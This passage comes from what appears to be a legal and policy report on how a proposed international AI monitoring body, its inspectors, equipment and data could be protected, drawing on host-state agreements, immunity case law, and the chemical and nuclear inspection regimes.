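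Both agreements also contain an equal-treatment clause. If Austria gives another intergovernmental organisation better terms on the same subject, it must offer them to the IAEA, and the Netherlands has made the OPCW a similar promise for future agreements. An unusually strong promise to an AI body, such as a five-day deadline for visas, could therefore oblige the host to extend it to organisations already based there. Hosts may resist new terms for this reason, and the older inspectorates have an interest in the AI body's negotiations.

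### How domestic law carries the promise

Since police and customs officers follow their own country's statutes, each host needs a way to turn the treaty into rules for them.

Switzerland's general statute, the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007), authorises the government to grant privileges, immunities and financial support to intergovernmental organisations and other listed bodies, without changing what they already have under international law. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council approves amendment to Host State Ordinance* (2018) explains that the power to grant them belongs to the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet. An ordinance sets out how much each type of body can receive, and the headquarters agreement supplements these rules. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Regime of privileges and immunities* adds two further sources, diplomatic law applied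 by analogy and government practice on questions the texts leave open. This system is quick and flexible, but it means that some of what an organisation enjoys in Geneva rests on government practice, which is easier to change than a treaty.

Austria's current statute, the Amtssitzgesetz, replaced a 1977 act on 1 May 2021 (Verfassungsgerichtshof [Constitutional Court], 2021). According to the Austrian government's explanatory notes, *609 der Beilagen XXVII. GP*, the old act was so narrow that the government could seldom use it. A headquarters agreement that needed even a clause on settling disputes could have to go through parliament as a full treaty. Now the government can grant the usual protections by regulation or by an agreement it concludes itself, though it needs the prior consent of parliament's main committee.

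The statute also covers bodies that are not international organisations in the full legal sense. One example in the notes is the Vienna secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use exports. The government can give such a body legal personality by regulation, so that it can rent offices and sign contracts. It can also grant the body much the same immunities as a full organisation. This would suit the coalition that Chesterman and Hall propose, which might want an office before it had a treaty.

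The host keeps some leverage through the detailed terms. Easier entry does not remove the need for a visa. Staff receive an identity card that shows police which immunities they hold, and the foreign ministry routinely consults the security authorities before issuing one, so an AI body should expect its host to check every inspector it hires. Austria must also refuse privileges that would violate human rights, and the notes specifically mention the right to a fair trial. That condition comes from a series of court cases that have shown the limits of immunity in practice.

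The Netherlands relies more on individual treaties, which can bind courts and officials directly under its constitution. One of them, a host-state treaty with the United Nations (*Gastlandverdrag tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Naties*), covers a UN centre for AI and robotics in The Hague.

### What the courts have allowed

An organisation's immunity is easiest to defend when the claimant has another way to pursue the claim. The leading European case is *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1999. Two computer programmers had worked for years at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, on contracts with outside firms. When the work ended, they argued that German law had made them employees of the agency. The German courts dismissed the claim because the agency was immune.

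The programmers then complained that Germany had violated Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights by denying them access to a court. The judges ruled against them, holding that immunity serves a legitimate purpose because it keeps individual governments from interfering in an organisation's work. But a state cannot escape its human rights duties by granting immunity, and an important question is whether the claimant had "reasonable alternative means" of protection. The programmers did, since they could have gone to the agency's own appeals board.

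A host state's courts can find an organisation's immunity unconstitutional if its staff have no proper alternative to a lawsuit, as happened in Austria to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, which has its headquarters in Vienna. In December 2017 OPEC dismissed an internal auditor who had worked there for 18 years, and the auditor later sued for €664,409 in pay. OPEC invoked its immunity. Its staff rules offered only a complaint to the secretary general, who, according to the auditor, had initiated the dismissal. In September 2022 Austria's Constitutional Court found OPEC's immunity from suit unconstitutional because there was no proper remedy (Verfassungsgerichtshof, 2022). It also found the clauses that made the headquarters inviolable unconstitutional, because they prevented anyone from serving the lawsuit. Austrian authorities were to stop applying all of these provisions after 30 September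 2024.

So a dispute over one person's salary put the protection of OPEC's building at risk. Austria would still have owed OPEC that protection under international law, but Austrian officials would have had to ignore the obligation. The damage was eventually contained. OPEC set up an appeals committee, Austria and OPEC amended their agreement, and in November 2024 the Verfassungsgerichtshof (2024) declined to hear a new challenge because it had too little prospect of success.

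The OPEC clauses that the court struck down, which the Verfassungsgerichtshof's *TE Vfgh Erkenntnis 2022/9/29* (2022) reproduces, closely resemble those in the IAEA's agreement. The court has also rejected a challenge to the IAEA's immunity, but on the procedural ground that the applicant challenged too few clauses. The IAEA has a better defence than OPEC had. Its agreement requires it to provide ways to settle private disputes, and in the Austrian litigation reported as the *International Atomic Energy Agency Immunity Case* (2021), the claimant could go to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff complaints for many organisations. In the OPEC case, Austria's government argued that customary law gives organisations immunity even without an agreement. The court disagreed, at least for an organisation that Austria has not joined and that offers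 no other remedy. An analysis on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog accepts the result but criticises the court for not sufficiently addressing the government's argument.

An international organisation can keep its immunity even when the people suing it have no other remedy. In the Mothers of Srebrenica litigation, relatives of men murdered in the Bosnian genocide of July 1995 sued the United Nations and the Netherlands in The Hague, because Dutch peacekeepers had failed to protect the victims. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity in 2012, although the relatives had nowhere else to sue it, and the European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2013. The European Court reasoned that national courts should not judge military operations under the Security Council's mandate, and that granting immunity without an alternative forum did not automatically violate Article 6. The claim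 against the Netherlands partly succeeded in 2019, when the Supreme Court held the state liable for 10 per cent of the losses of the relatives of some 350 men whom the peacekeepers had sent out of their compound.

American courts decide immunity under a statute and do not ask whether claimants have another remedy. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, farmers and fishermen from the Indian state of Gujarat sued the World Bank's private lending arm in Washington over pollution from a coal-fired power station it had helped to finance. A 1945 act gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, which at the time was practically complete. Congress has since allowed suits against foreign governments in several situations, especially over commercial activity, and in 2019 the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that these limits also apply to international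 organisations. The judges added that an organisation's founding treaty can provide for more immunity. The farmers and fishermen still lost, because lower courts found that the conduct they were suing over had mostly taken place in India.

### A company sues the monitoring body

None of these cases involved an inspectorate and a technology company, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. Suppose an employee of the monitoring body has passed an AI company's training code to a competitor, and the body has also halted one of the company's training runs for a month, leaving thousands of chips idle.

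If the company sued in Vienna or The Hague over the leaked code, the body would plead immunity. The OPCW's agreement allows suits over road accidents and personal injury, but those exceptions would not cover a stolen secret. The company would cite *Waite and Kennedy*, because companies also have a right to a fair trial. If the body offered arbitration or a tribunal, the court would very likely dismiss the case. If it offered neither, the company would be in roughly the same position as the OPEC auditor. Functional immunity should not protect the employee, because selling secrets is not an official act, but a senior official with diplomatic protection could be tried only if the body waived immunity.

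A company would find it harder to win a claim over a halted training run. Stopping dangerous training would be the body's central task, and a court could apply the idea from the Srebrenica case that judges should not second-guess an organisation's core mission. But the European judges in that case relied heavily on the Security Council's authority, so a body founded by an ordinary treaty or a coalition of the willing could not count on the same deference. The company might also have sued the wrong party, because in the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese representatives approve each run rather than the body's own staff.

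Most of the largest potential claimants are American, so the *Jam* ruling may matter more than either European case. The 1945 act would give the body immunity only if the president had designated it, and even then the company could sue under one of the exceptions that apply to foreign governments. A court would be unlikely to call halting a run commercial, because it is an act of regulation. The outcome of a claim over the leak is less certain. American law allows some claims for damage to property in the United States, but it excludes those over discretionary decisions and interference with contracts, and courts have been strict about where the wrong took place. A leak by an inspector at a Texas data centre would therefore be riskier for the body than one from a server in Vienna. The body's founders could remove most of this doubt by writing full immunity into the treaty, if the United States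 gave that clause effect in its own law.

A company that cannot sue the body may sue a state instead, as the relatives of Srebrenica victims did. Both headquarters agreements give the host some protection by providing that it bears no international responsibility for the organisation's acts merely because it is the host. They do not protect the inspected state, whose own officials would probably enforce the halt. For an American company, a claim against its own government may be the most realistic route to compensation.

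### A tribunal of the body's own

Both agreements require the organisation to provide "appropriate methods" of settling private disputes, but neither specifies the methods. An AI body could meet this duty with an internal claims tribunal, a small panel of judges who hear cases against the body and can award money.

The legal case for a tribunal is strong in Europe. Under the decisions that the Verfassungsgerichtshof summarised in the OPEC case, the alternative to a national court may offer slightly weaker guarantees, and it fails only if it is manifestly deficient. An inexpensive tribunal would thus protect the body's immunity from a costly defeat in court. It could also hear evidence in private, so a company would not have to describe its secret in public to prove the secret's value. Companies might also cooperate more willingly with inspectors if they knew they would be compensated for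 a leak. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the OPCW is not liable when its staff breach confidentiality. A special commission handles disputes between the organisation and a member state over such breaches, but a company has no standing of its own there.

The main objection is that the tribunal could weaken the inspectorate it was meant to protect. A month of idle chips at a large data centre might cost more than the body's annual budget, and the member states would have to pay the award. Inspectors who knew this might hesitate to halt a run on worrying but incomplete evidence, which is the kind they would usually have. Rich companies could also file claims to tie up staff and learn how the body detects cheating. Critics from the other side would say that judges paid by the defendant are not independent, and a national court might agree.

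The objection is persuasive for halted runs but much less so for leaks. A body that leaks a secret has broken a promise, and having to pay for the loss gives it a reason to guard the next one. Halting a run in good faith is part of its job, even if the run later turns out to have been harmless. The tribunal could therefore award compensation for leaks up to a fixed limit, backed by insurance or a reserve fund. For halts, it could award compensation only if the body acted in bad faith or outside its powers, and it should have no power to order a run to restart. An outside authority, such as the president of the International Court of Justice, could appoint the judges for single long terms, so that they would not depend on the Director-General for appointment or renewal.

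It is uncertain whether a European court would accept such narrow review of a halt, because nearly all the existing cases concern staff. The host would have to defend the arrangement in its own courts, as Austria did for OPEC. The founders would be safer writing the tribunal into the treaty before they sign a headquarters agreement, while every candidate for the seat still wants to please them.

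## What protects inspectors outside the host country?

A headquarters agreement binds only the host, and most of the large data centres an AI monitoring body would want to inspect are in the United States and China. Its inspectors would therefore need other protection while gathering evidence.

The Green Climate Fund shows how slowly an organisation gains immunities outside its host country if its founders don't provide for them. South Korea, the host, could not make promises on behalf of the many other countries where the fund pays for projects. In 2014 the fund asked whether it could share the UN's immunities and was told no, according to Fox News' *10 billion UN-linked climate change fund wants immunity from prosecution*. It then had to approach governments one by one. *Template for the Bilateral Agreement on Privileges and Immunities* (2016), published by the fund, records that some board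 members thought the fund was asking for more in its standard text than UN bodies receive. When Samoa signed, the total was nine countries, according to the fund's *Samoa grants Privileges and Immunities status to GCF*. The fund was still adding countries in July 2024, when *GCF strengthens bilateral cooperation with Costa Rica and Tajikistan* announced two more.

Another organisation based in South Korea, the Global Green Growth Institute, had similar trouble. In *Membership, Host Country Agreements, and Country Programming* (2024), its management blamed missing agreements for "ongoing risks and challenges for its staff and operations". Governments generally welcome these two organisations because they bring money or advice. Inspectors come to look for cheating, so they should have protection before their first visit.

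### The chemical and nuclear rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the fullest rules for inspectors, in Part II of its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The annex is part of the treaty, so every member accepts these rules by joining. The United States and China are both members.

The IAEA covers the same subject in several texts. Its immunities are in a separate treaty, the *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959), reproduced by the Centre for International Law. Most of the deadlines are in the Additional Protocol, which a state concludes on top of its safeguards agreement, the basic treaty under which the agency checks that state's nuclear material. The agency's board made one model text the standard for these protocols, according to Veritas' *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. The version for EU states without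 nuclear weapons, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Safeguards Agreement* (1998), keeps the model's article numbers. The right to reject inspectors at any time comes from paragraph 9 of the model safeguards agreement, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

| | Chemical convention (Verification Annex, Part II) | IAEA (1959 agreement, Additional Protocol, model safeguards agreement) |
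|---|---|---|
| Refusing a proposed inspector | Within 30 days; silence means acceptance (para 2) | Within three months; silence means acceptance (Protocol, Art. 11) |
| Dropping an accepted inspector | At any time, with effect after 30 days, but not after notice of an inspection (paras 4–5) | At any time (model agreement, para 9) |
| Visas | Within 30 days, valid for at least two years (para 10) | Within one month, valid for at least one year (Protocol, Art. 12) |
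| Arrest | The inviolability of a diplomat (para 11(a)) | Immunity from arrest as far as the work requires (1959, s. 23(a)) |
| Equipment | Inviolable if approved; the state may check its identity on entry (paras 11(d), 27–29) | Immune from search and seizure as agency property, wherever it is (1959, s. 4) |
| Papers | Inviolable (para 11(c)) | Inviolable (1959, ss. 5, 23(c)) |
| Transit | Covered in every member state (para 12) | Covered in states that have accepted the agreement (1959, ss. 18(b), 23) |
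| Contact with headquarters | Throughout the visit, on the team's own approved equipment (para 44) | Free communication, including automatic transmission of readings (Protocol, Art. 14) |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can reject an inspector without giving a reason. It must do so before it is notified of an inspection, so it cannot wait to see who is coming and then remove someone from the team. It must also leave enough names on the list for the secretariat to rotate its staff. If it rejects too many, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council (para 7), though the council's members are governments and may prefer to avoid a quarrel.

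The visa deadlines work if the state issues visas in advance, even though they seem generous to the state. An AI body that promised visits within 24 hours, as Scher and colleagues propose, would need all its inspectors to hold valid visas before anyone knew which site they would visit. The chemical convention achieves this by requiring long visas for everyone on the accepted list. Under the 1959 agreement, states need only handle applications "as speedily as possible" (s. 30). The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives states 48 hours from the application, but the treaty has never entered into force, so nobody knows whether consulates would meet that deadline.

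The two sets of rules also differ on protection from arrest. Police may not arrest a chemical weapons inspector on mission even for an ordinary crime, although inspectors must obey local law and the Director-General can waive their immunity from the courts. An IAEA inspector is protected from arrest only as far as the work requires, so a hostile police force could dispute whether the protection applies. Under both sets of rules, immunity for official acts continues after the inspector goes home.

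The chemical convention also protects the observers that a state may send to watch a challenge inspection it has requested. They receive the same immunities as inspectors, except those for samples and equipment (para 15). An AI treaty could similarly extend inspectors' immunities to the American and Chinese representatives who would approve training runs under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

An AI body would probably have to depart furthest from the chemical model in its rules on equipment. Under that model, all the members approve a list of permitted equipment, and the inspected state may check at the border that each item matches its description. That check is reasonable for a chemical detector, but a device that measures a data centre's power or network traffic would probably contain a computer, and the state would worry about what else it recorded. The inspectors would worry that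 a customs technician had altered it. They could bring two identical devices and let the state choose one to take apart. Because every government must approve the list, it might also fall behind the chips that the equipment is meant to measure.

An inspected state can limit when inspectors visit and what they see. The Additional Protocol requires 24 hours' notice for most visits, or two hours for another building on a site where inspectors are already working (Art. 4). Unless the state agrees otherwise, visits must take place during regular working hours, a limit that makes little sense for a training run that continues all night. The state can also ask for "managed access", arrangements that hide sensitive information but still let inspectors reach a credible conclusion (Art. 7). In a data centre, the operator might cover customers' names and block access to the models while leaving the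 power meters and chip serial numbers visible.

### What the United States and China have accepted

By March 2025, 100 parties had accepted the 1959 agreement, according to the IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025). China accepted it in July 1984. The United States had still not accepted it by June 2026, according to the entry *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. France and the United Arab Emirates have not accepted it either. Nor has Austria, but it has the headquarters agreement instead.

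In the United States, the agency relies on the 1945 act on international organisations, which covers it as a designated organisation, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. The act protects staff from lawsuits over official acts and the organisation's property from search, but it does not bar police from arresting an inspector. A safeguards agreement can add immunities, and the model text calls for them, so the gap in protection is smaller than the list of parties suggests.

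China accepted the 1959 agreement with a reservation against sending disputes to the International Court of Justice, whose opinion both sides must otherwise accept (s. 34). The original wording seemed to exclude all of section 26, on abuse of immunities. China explained in a note of August 2018 that it objected only to the court's role; the IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* reproduces the note in a collection of reservations. China therefore accepts the rest of section 26, which requires a state that suspects abuse to consult the agency and forbids it to withhold immunities in a way that stops the agency's main work, but no outside judge can decide whether China has complied.

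Other reservations in the same collection would cause more problems for an AI body. Jordan and Morocco deny the immunities to their own nationals who work for the agency at home. Chile reserves the right to expropriate the agency's property in the national interest. An AI body might employ local engineers and leave expensive monitoring equipment in data centres for years, so it should try to exclude both kinds of reservation.

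The great powers also negotiate separate terms for access. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states have Additional Protocols that differ substantially from the model, according to *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), a summary by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The American protocol covers only civilian sites, excludes activities of direct importance to national security, and lets the United States decide when and where to apply managed access. An AI agreement on those terms would leave out military data centres.

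The United States and China have thus both accepted diplomatic-level protection for chemical inspectors, while their commitments to nuclear inspectors are less complete. The most likely reason is that the chemical convention itself contains the inspectors' immunities, so governments accepted them by joining and had no separate agreement they could decline to sign. An AI body's founders would do well to put its inspectors' immunities in the main treaty too.

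### Search warrants in the United States

An inspector with full immunity may still be refused entry to a data centre. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and no treaty can override the Constitution. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. For routine inspections, a judge can issue an administrative warrant based on a reasonable and neutral plan for choosing sites, without the probable cause to expect evidence of a crime that a criminal search warrant requires.

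Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the US government must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner can refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. Part X of the convention's Verification Annex partly allows for this by letting a state take account of its constitutional duties on searches when it grants access. But the act also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a right the convention does not contain. The Senate added a condition that no sample could leave the country for analysis.

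These exceptions have had little testing. No member of the chemical convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the criminal-warrant procedure has never been used under a treaty deadline.

Administrative warrants would probably be enough for an AI body's visits to registered clusters. Inspecting a suspected secret cluster in a warehouse would be much harder. Congress would first have to make undeclared training a crime. The government would then have to show a judge probable cause within the 24 hours allowed by the draft, perhaps using a whistleblower's account or a foreign intelligence report that it did not want to reveal. Congress could ease the problem by making consent to inspections a condition of running a large data centre. It might also argue that AI is a "closely regulated" industry, for which the Supreme Court has allowed some inspections without a warrant. The court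 has included gun dealers and mines in that category but excluded hotels in 2015, so the argument is uncertain.

The chemical act lets American companies sue the United States for losses caused by an inspection, including losses caused by the OPCW's own staff. This spares the organisation a lawsuit, and the government that agreed to the inspections pays instead. American companies would want the same right under an AI treaty.

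The American statute on nuclear inspections is even more restrictive. Its findings, available on the federal publishing service GovInfo, describe American participation in the Additional Protocol as "completely voluntary". OpenJurist's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* reproduces rules that keep inspectors under escort at all times, withhold classified information from them, and bar nationals of any country on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran.

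The statute reproduced in full in OpenJurist's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* also excludes research data unless the protocol specifically requires access to it. This exclusion hardly hinders nuclear inspectors, because they mainly track nuclear material. The same exclusion in an AI law could deny inspectors the training code and experiment logs they most need to see.

### Secrecy and espionage laws in China

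China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers documents, data and other materials relating to national security and interests, whether or not they are classified, and lets investigators examine a suspect's electronic devices. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, extends protection to "work secrets", sensitive official information that falls short of a state secret. Power readings from a data centre with military customers could plausibly fall under either law.

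A foreign inspector with treaty immunity should still be safe in China, because treaties that China has joined override its 1986 regulations on diplomatic immunity, except for provisions on which it has made a reservation. The Chinese engineers who answer the inspector's questions are at greater risk, because the treaty gives them no immunity. In March 2023, police in Beijing raided the office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained its five Chinese employees. The official suspicion was illegal business activity, not espionage, but an engineer asked to explain a gap in a data centre's records would probably remember the case.

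Inspections can still take place under these laws. China has received hundreds of OPCW inspections, including some of chemical weapons that Japan abandoned there during the Second World War. Chinese officials have wide discretion over what counts as secret, so they can authorise an inspection almost as easily as obstruct one. An AI treaty should require each state to give its citizens written permission to answer inspectors' questions and a written promise not to punish them for truthful answers. The promise would be hard to enforce, but it might make an engineer more willing to talk.

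### Iran removes the inspectors

Iran accepted the IAEA's 1959 agreement in 1974, so the agency's inspectors have long had immunity from arrest there. That immunity did not stop Iran from excluding several inspectors experienced in uranium enrichment in September 2023, by withdrawing their designation. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) said that the agency had lost about a third of its core group of experts for the country. He condemned the step but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) said that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors, and that there were already no American or British ones.

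In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The following month Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), citing security and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Inspectors had been due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

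Since the June 2025 strikes, the only Iranian facility inspectors have entered is the undamaged power station at Bushehr, most recently in September 2026. They should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but they have been unable to verify Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms for a year and a half. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the agency's board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran replied that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, Newsday reported. It also warned that others could misuse what inspectors learned, and complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

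Immunity law was largely irrelevant in Iran, because immunities do little for an inspector who has no right to be in the country. An AI treaty could limit how many inspectors a state may reject in a year and require a replacement within days. A ban on rejecting inspectors by nationality would be fairer, but the United States already rejects some on that basis by statute and would probably refuse. No rule on designating inspectors would have dealt with the collapse of inspections in Iran in 2025, which followed a war.

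The fear that inspection data will guide an attack would be at least as strong with AI. The draft by Scher and colleagues envisages action to disrupt forbidden AI development if other pressure fails. A country's chip register would give the address of every large cluster there, and its government would know that rivals might one day use the list to plan sabotage or air strikes. It might register its chips anyway, to avoid suspicion or to see the other side's list, but promises about the inspectors' conduct would not remove the danger.

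### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

Governments also fear that immunity will shield spies, and the best evidence for this comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its inspectors had the immunities of UN experts, but Iraqi forces still held 44 UNSCOM and IAEA inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days in September 1991, after the team refused to give up documents about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Iraq gave way under Security Council pressure, and the inspectors kept the documents.

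UNSCOM depended on governments for much of its work. They lent it many of its inspectors and continued to pay them, and the United States provided a U-2 spy plane. When Iraq kept moving evidence, the commission began to intercept the radio traffic of the units it suspected, with American, British and Israeli help. Scott Ritter, an American inspector involved in this work, resigned in August 1998 and later accused Washington of taking over the operation for its own purposes.

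In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that American agencies had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's network of remote cameras and used it for nearly three years to listen to the Iraqi military without telling the commission. American officials defended their assistance to UNSCOM as support for disarmament. Much of the detail comes from unnamed officials and from Ritter, who had fallen out with the government, so parts of the story remain uncertain. But the broad charge that a national intelligence service used the inspections for its own ends is well supported.

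Immunity helped the spies, because Iraq had no right to open UNSCOM's equipment. But the commission's dependence on borrowed staff and technology gave them the opportunity. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before four days of American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return. The staff of its successor, UNMOVIC, were UN employees. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but refused to give them information in exchange.

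An AI body could adopt the same rule on staff, and border checks like the chemical convention's would make hiding a microphone riskier than it was in Iraq. Intelligence work is harder to keep out of the plan by Scher and colleagues, which relies on national agencies to find hidden chips and shares the body's findings with the United States and China. The arrangement treats those two countries equally, but a data centre in India or France would in effect be admitting two foreign governments, and its owners might reasonably see the inspectors as authorised spies.

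### One device from Vienna to Guizhou

Suppose an AI monitoring body in Vienna sends a Brazilian engineer to a data centre in Guizhou, China, with a device that measures power use. The engineer changes planes in Dubai. No treaty yet covers this trip, so the engineer's protection would depend on which existing rules the body's founders copy.

The engineer's protection begins before the flight, with designation and a visa. If China has accepted the engineer and issued a long visa under rules like paragraphs 2 and 10 of the chemical annex, it cannot remove the engineer from the team after hearing of the visit. The headquarters agreement applies on the way to Vienna airport. A clause like the Dutch one on inspectors would give the engineer priority at security checks and let the device leave the country.

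Dubai is the weak point under the nuclear model. The United Arab Emirates has not accepted the IAEA's 1959 agreement, and if it did not accept the AI body's equivalent either, that agreement would not stop customs officers from opening the device. Under the chemical model, transit protection comes with membership, so if the Emirates had joined the AI treaty, paragraph 12 would protect the engineer from arrest and the papers and device from search. If it had not joined, the body should choose another route or charter an aircraft, which the chemical rules allow when scheduled flights cannot get a team there in time (para 22).

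Chinese border officials may not arrest the engineer (para 11(a)), but they may check that the device is the approved model (para 29). They may turn the device away if its documents or seals are missing. China must help the team reach the site within 12 hours of its arrival in the country (para 36). An escort may accompany the engineer around the data centre but must not cause delay (para 41).

Once the device records readings, they are protected separately from it as part of the inspection team's records. Paragraph 11(c) makes them inviolable, even if a Chinese official thinks they reveal a state secret. A rule like Article 14 of the Additional Protocol would let the engineer send them to Vienna at once. That article also requires the agency to take account of commercially sensitive information, so China might insist on agreeing beforehand which figures could leave. If the readings stay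 on the device, the engineer has to carry them back through Dubai with whatever protection, if any, applied on the outward journey. The rules on archives cover their storage in Vienna.

If the data centre were in Texas, the chemical model would protect the engineer, the device and the readings in the same way, subject to any exceptions that Congress made. Under the nuclear model, the 1945 act would protect the device from search and protect the readings as archives, but the engineer would have no general immunity from arrest unless another agreement provided it. The engineer would need a warrant from a judge to enter without the owner's consent.

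## What protects the data an AI inspectorate would hold?

Once the power readings from Guizhou reach Vienna, they join the AI monitoring body's other data on its members. The main legal protection for this data is a rule that diplomats wrote for paper files. How well it protects the data depends on what the files contain, who else has copies and who runs the computers.

### What the files might contain

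A leak of the chip register that Scher and colleagues propose would help an enemy choose targets and show rivals how much computing power a country has in total. The advance notices of chip transfers would also interest thieves, because states would settle the route and handover of shipments abroad with the body. A lorry carrying 400 H100s would hold about $12.5 million worth of chips at 2025 prices.

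Training code and logs would be worth most to competitors. They show which methods a company tried and which worked, so a rival could skip the expensive failures, and the owner might never find out. Leaked training data could also hurt people outside the industry, because it may include medical records, bank details or classified documents.

The value of a copied model would vary enormously. A training run just below the draft's ban of 10^24 operations takes one H100 about 280,000 hours, or a thousand of them about 12 days. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour per chip, that costs $700,000, which most AI companies could afford to lose. But the draft also lets owners continue training models they made before the agreement, using up to 10^23 operations. If they use more than 10^22, the body could ask for a copy of the result. That copy would include everything the older model had learned,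 which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Under a milder agreement with a higher ceiling, the body could also hold copies of the newest models.

Test results would show what a model can do and how to get past its safeguards. Attackers could use a leaked report as instructions until the model's owner fixed the weaknesses. A bad result could also move a company's share price, which would tempt staff to trade on the result.

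Some of the most sensitive files would be very small, such as an inspection plan or a whistleblower's name. A plan for next week's inspections is sensitive for only a few days, but a leak in that time could let someone empty a warehouse before inspectors arrive. A whistleblower whose name leaked could go to prison, and would have no remedy comparable to a company's ability to develop a new method after a leak.

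### Archives "wherever located"

The standard clause is broadly worded. The IAEA's 1959 agreement makes the agency's archives, and all documents "belonging to it or held by it", inviolable "wherever located". "Held by it" covers papers that a state has only lent to the agency, and "belonging to it" should cover the agency's own files on a rented server. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, quoted in Allen & Overy's *The inviolability of diplomatic mission documents*, similarly protects an embassy's archives "at any time and wherever they may be".

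Copies of an electronic file may be on a server in Vienna, a backup in another country, an analyst's laptop and the computers of several governments. The clause protects each copy only from states that have accepted it. It also forbids search and seizure only by officials, so it does little against hackers. A hacker can copy a file and leave the original untouched, which may make the theft harder to notice than that of a paper file.

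Officials may be able to get the data without entering the inspectorate's building, by sending an order to the company that stores it. Since 2018, American law has let prosecutors demand data from American providers even when the servers are abroad. The 1945 act on international organisations should block such an order, because it protects an organisation's property from searches "by whomsoever held". That protection lasts only while the president lets the body keep its immunity.

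A British case about a leaked cable shows how judges may treat copies. Britain had removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, to make way for an American military base. In 2010 it created a protected marine area around the islands. WikiLeaks obtained an American embassy cable about conversations between US and British officials, and two British newspapers published it. Olivier Bancoult, who led the islanders' campaign, argued that the cable showed the marine area was really meant to stop them from going home. The British government replied that the cable belonged to the embassy's archives, so no court could look at it. The trial judges at first let Bancoult's lawyers question an official about the cable but then changed their minds, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary.

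In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the trial judges should have admitted the cable. According to *Wikileaks cables are admissible in English court proceedings*, a note by the law firm CMS, a document keeps its protection only if it is still part of the embassy's archives and has not spread so widely that it is no longer confidential. The cable met neither condition. The leaker had most probably taken it from the State Department's files, and the abstract in the law report *Regina (Bancoult) v. Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2021) places the likely source in electronic storage in the United States. The press had then made it public through no fault of the islanders.

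The general rule still stands after the ruling. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) explains that a host's courts may not use documents from an embassy's archives, or copies of them, unless the embassy's government expressly agrees or the circumstances are extraordinary. The islanders gained little from the ruling, because the majority thought the cable would not have changed the result.

*Bancoult* concerned an embassy, and courts elsewhere may disagree with it. But its reasoning is awkward for a monitoring body that shares its files with governments, as the draft by Scher and colleagues requires. If someone stole an American agency's copy of a Chinese company's training log and a competitor used it in a London patent case, the judge might well find that the stolen copy had never been in the body's archives. If the thief had also published it online, the second condition would fail as well.

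The founders could close this gap by stating in the treaty that the body's records remain part of its archives when a member government holds them, and stay protected after a leak. Members' courts would then have to refuse the stolen log as evidence, but the competitor's engineers would still have read it.

### Grades, access and penalties

Confidentiality rules deal mainly with leaks by insiders. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* begins by limiting what the OPCW collects. Inspectors may ask only for what their task requires, and they may not record anything unrelated they happen to see. Where possible, the secretariat stores data in a form that does not identify the plant. Each job description states which confidential information the employee may see, and a state gets at least 30 days' notice before anyone receives clearance for files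 about it.

In its policy on confidentiality, the OPCW (2017) sorts secrets into three grades, according to the harm that a leak would do:

| Grade | Harm from disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would be "prejudicial" to a state, a company or the convention | Routine confidential letters, general reports on inspections |
| Protected | May cause substantial damage | Inspection plans and travel arrangements, unpublished production methods |
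| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Samples, site plans, lists of a plant's customers |

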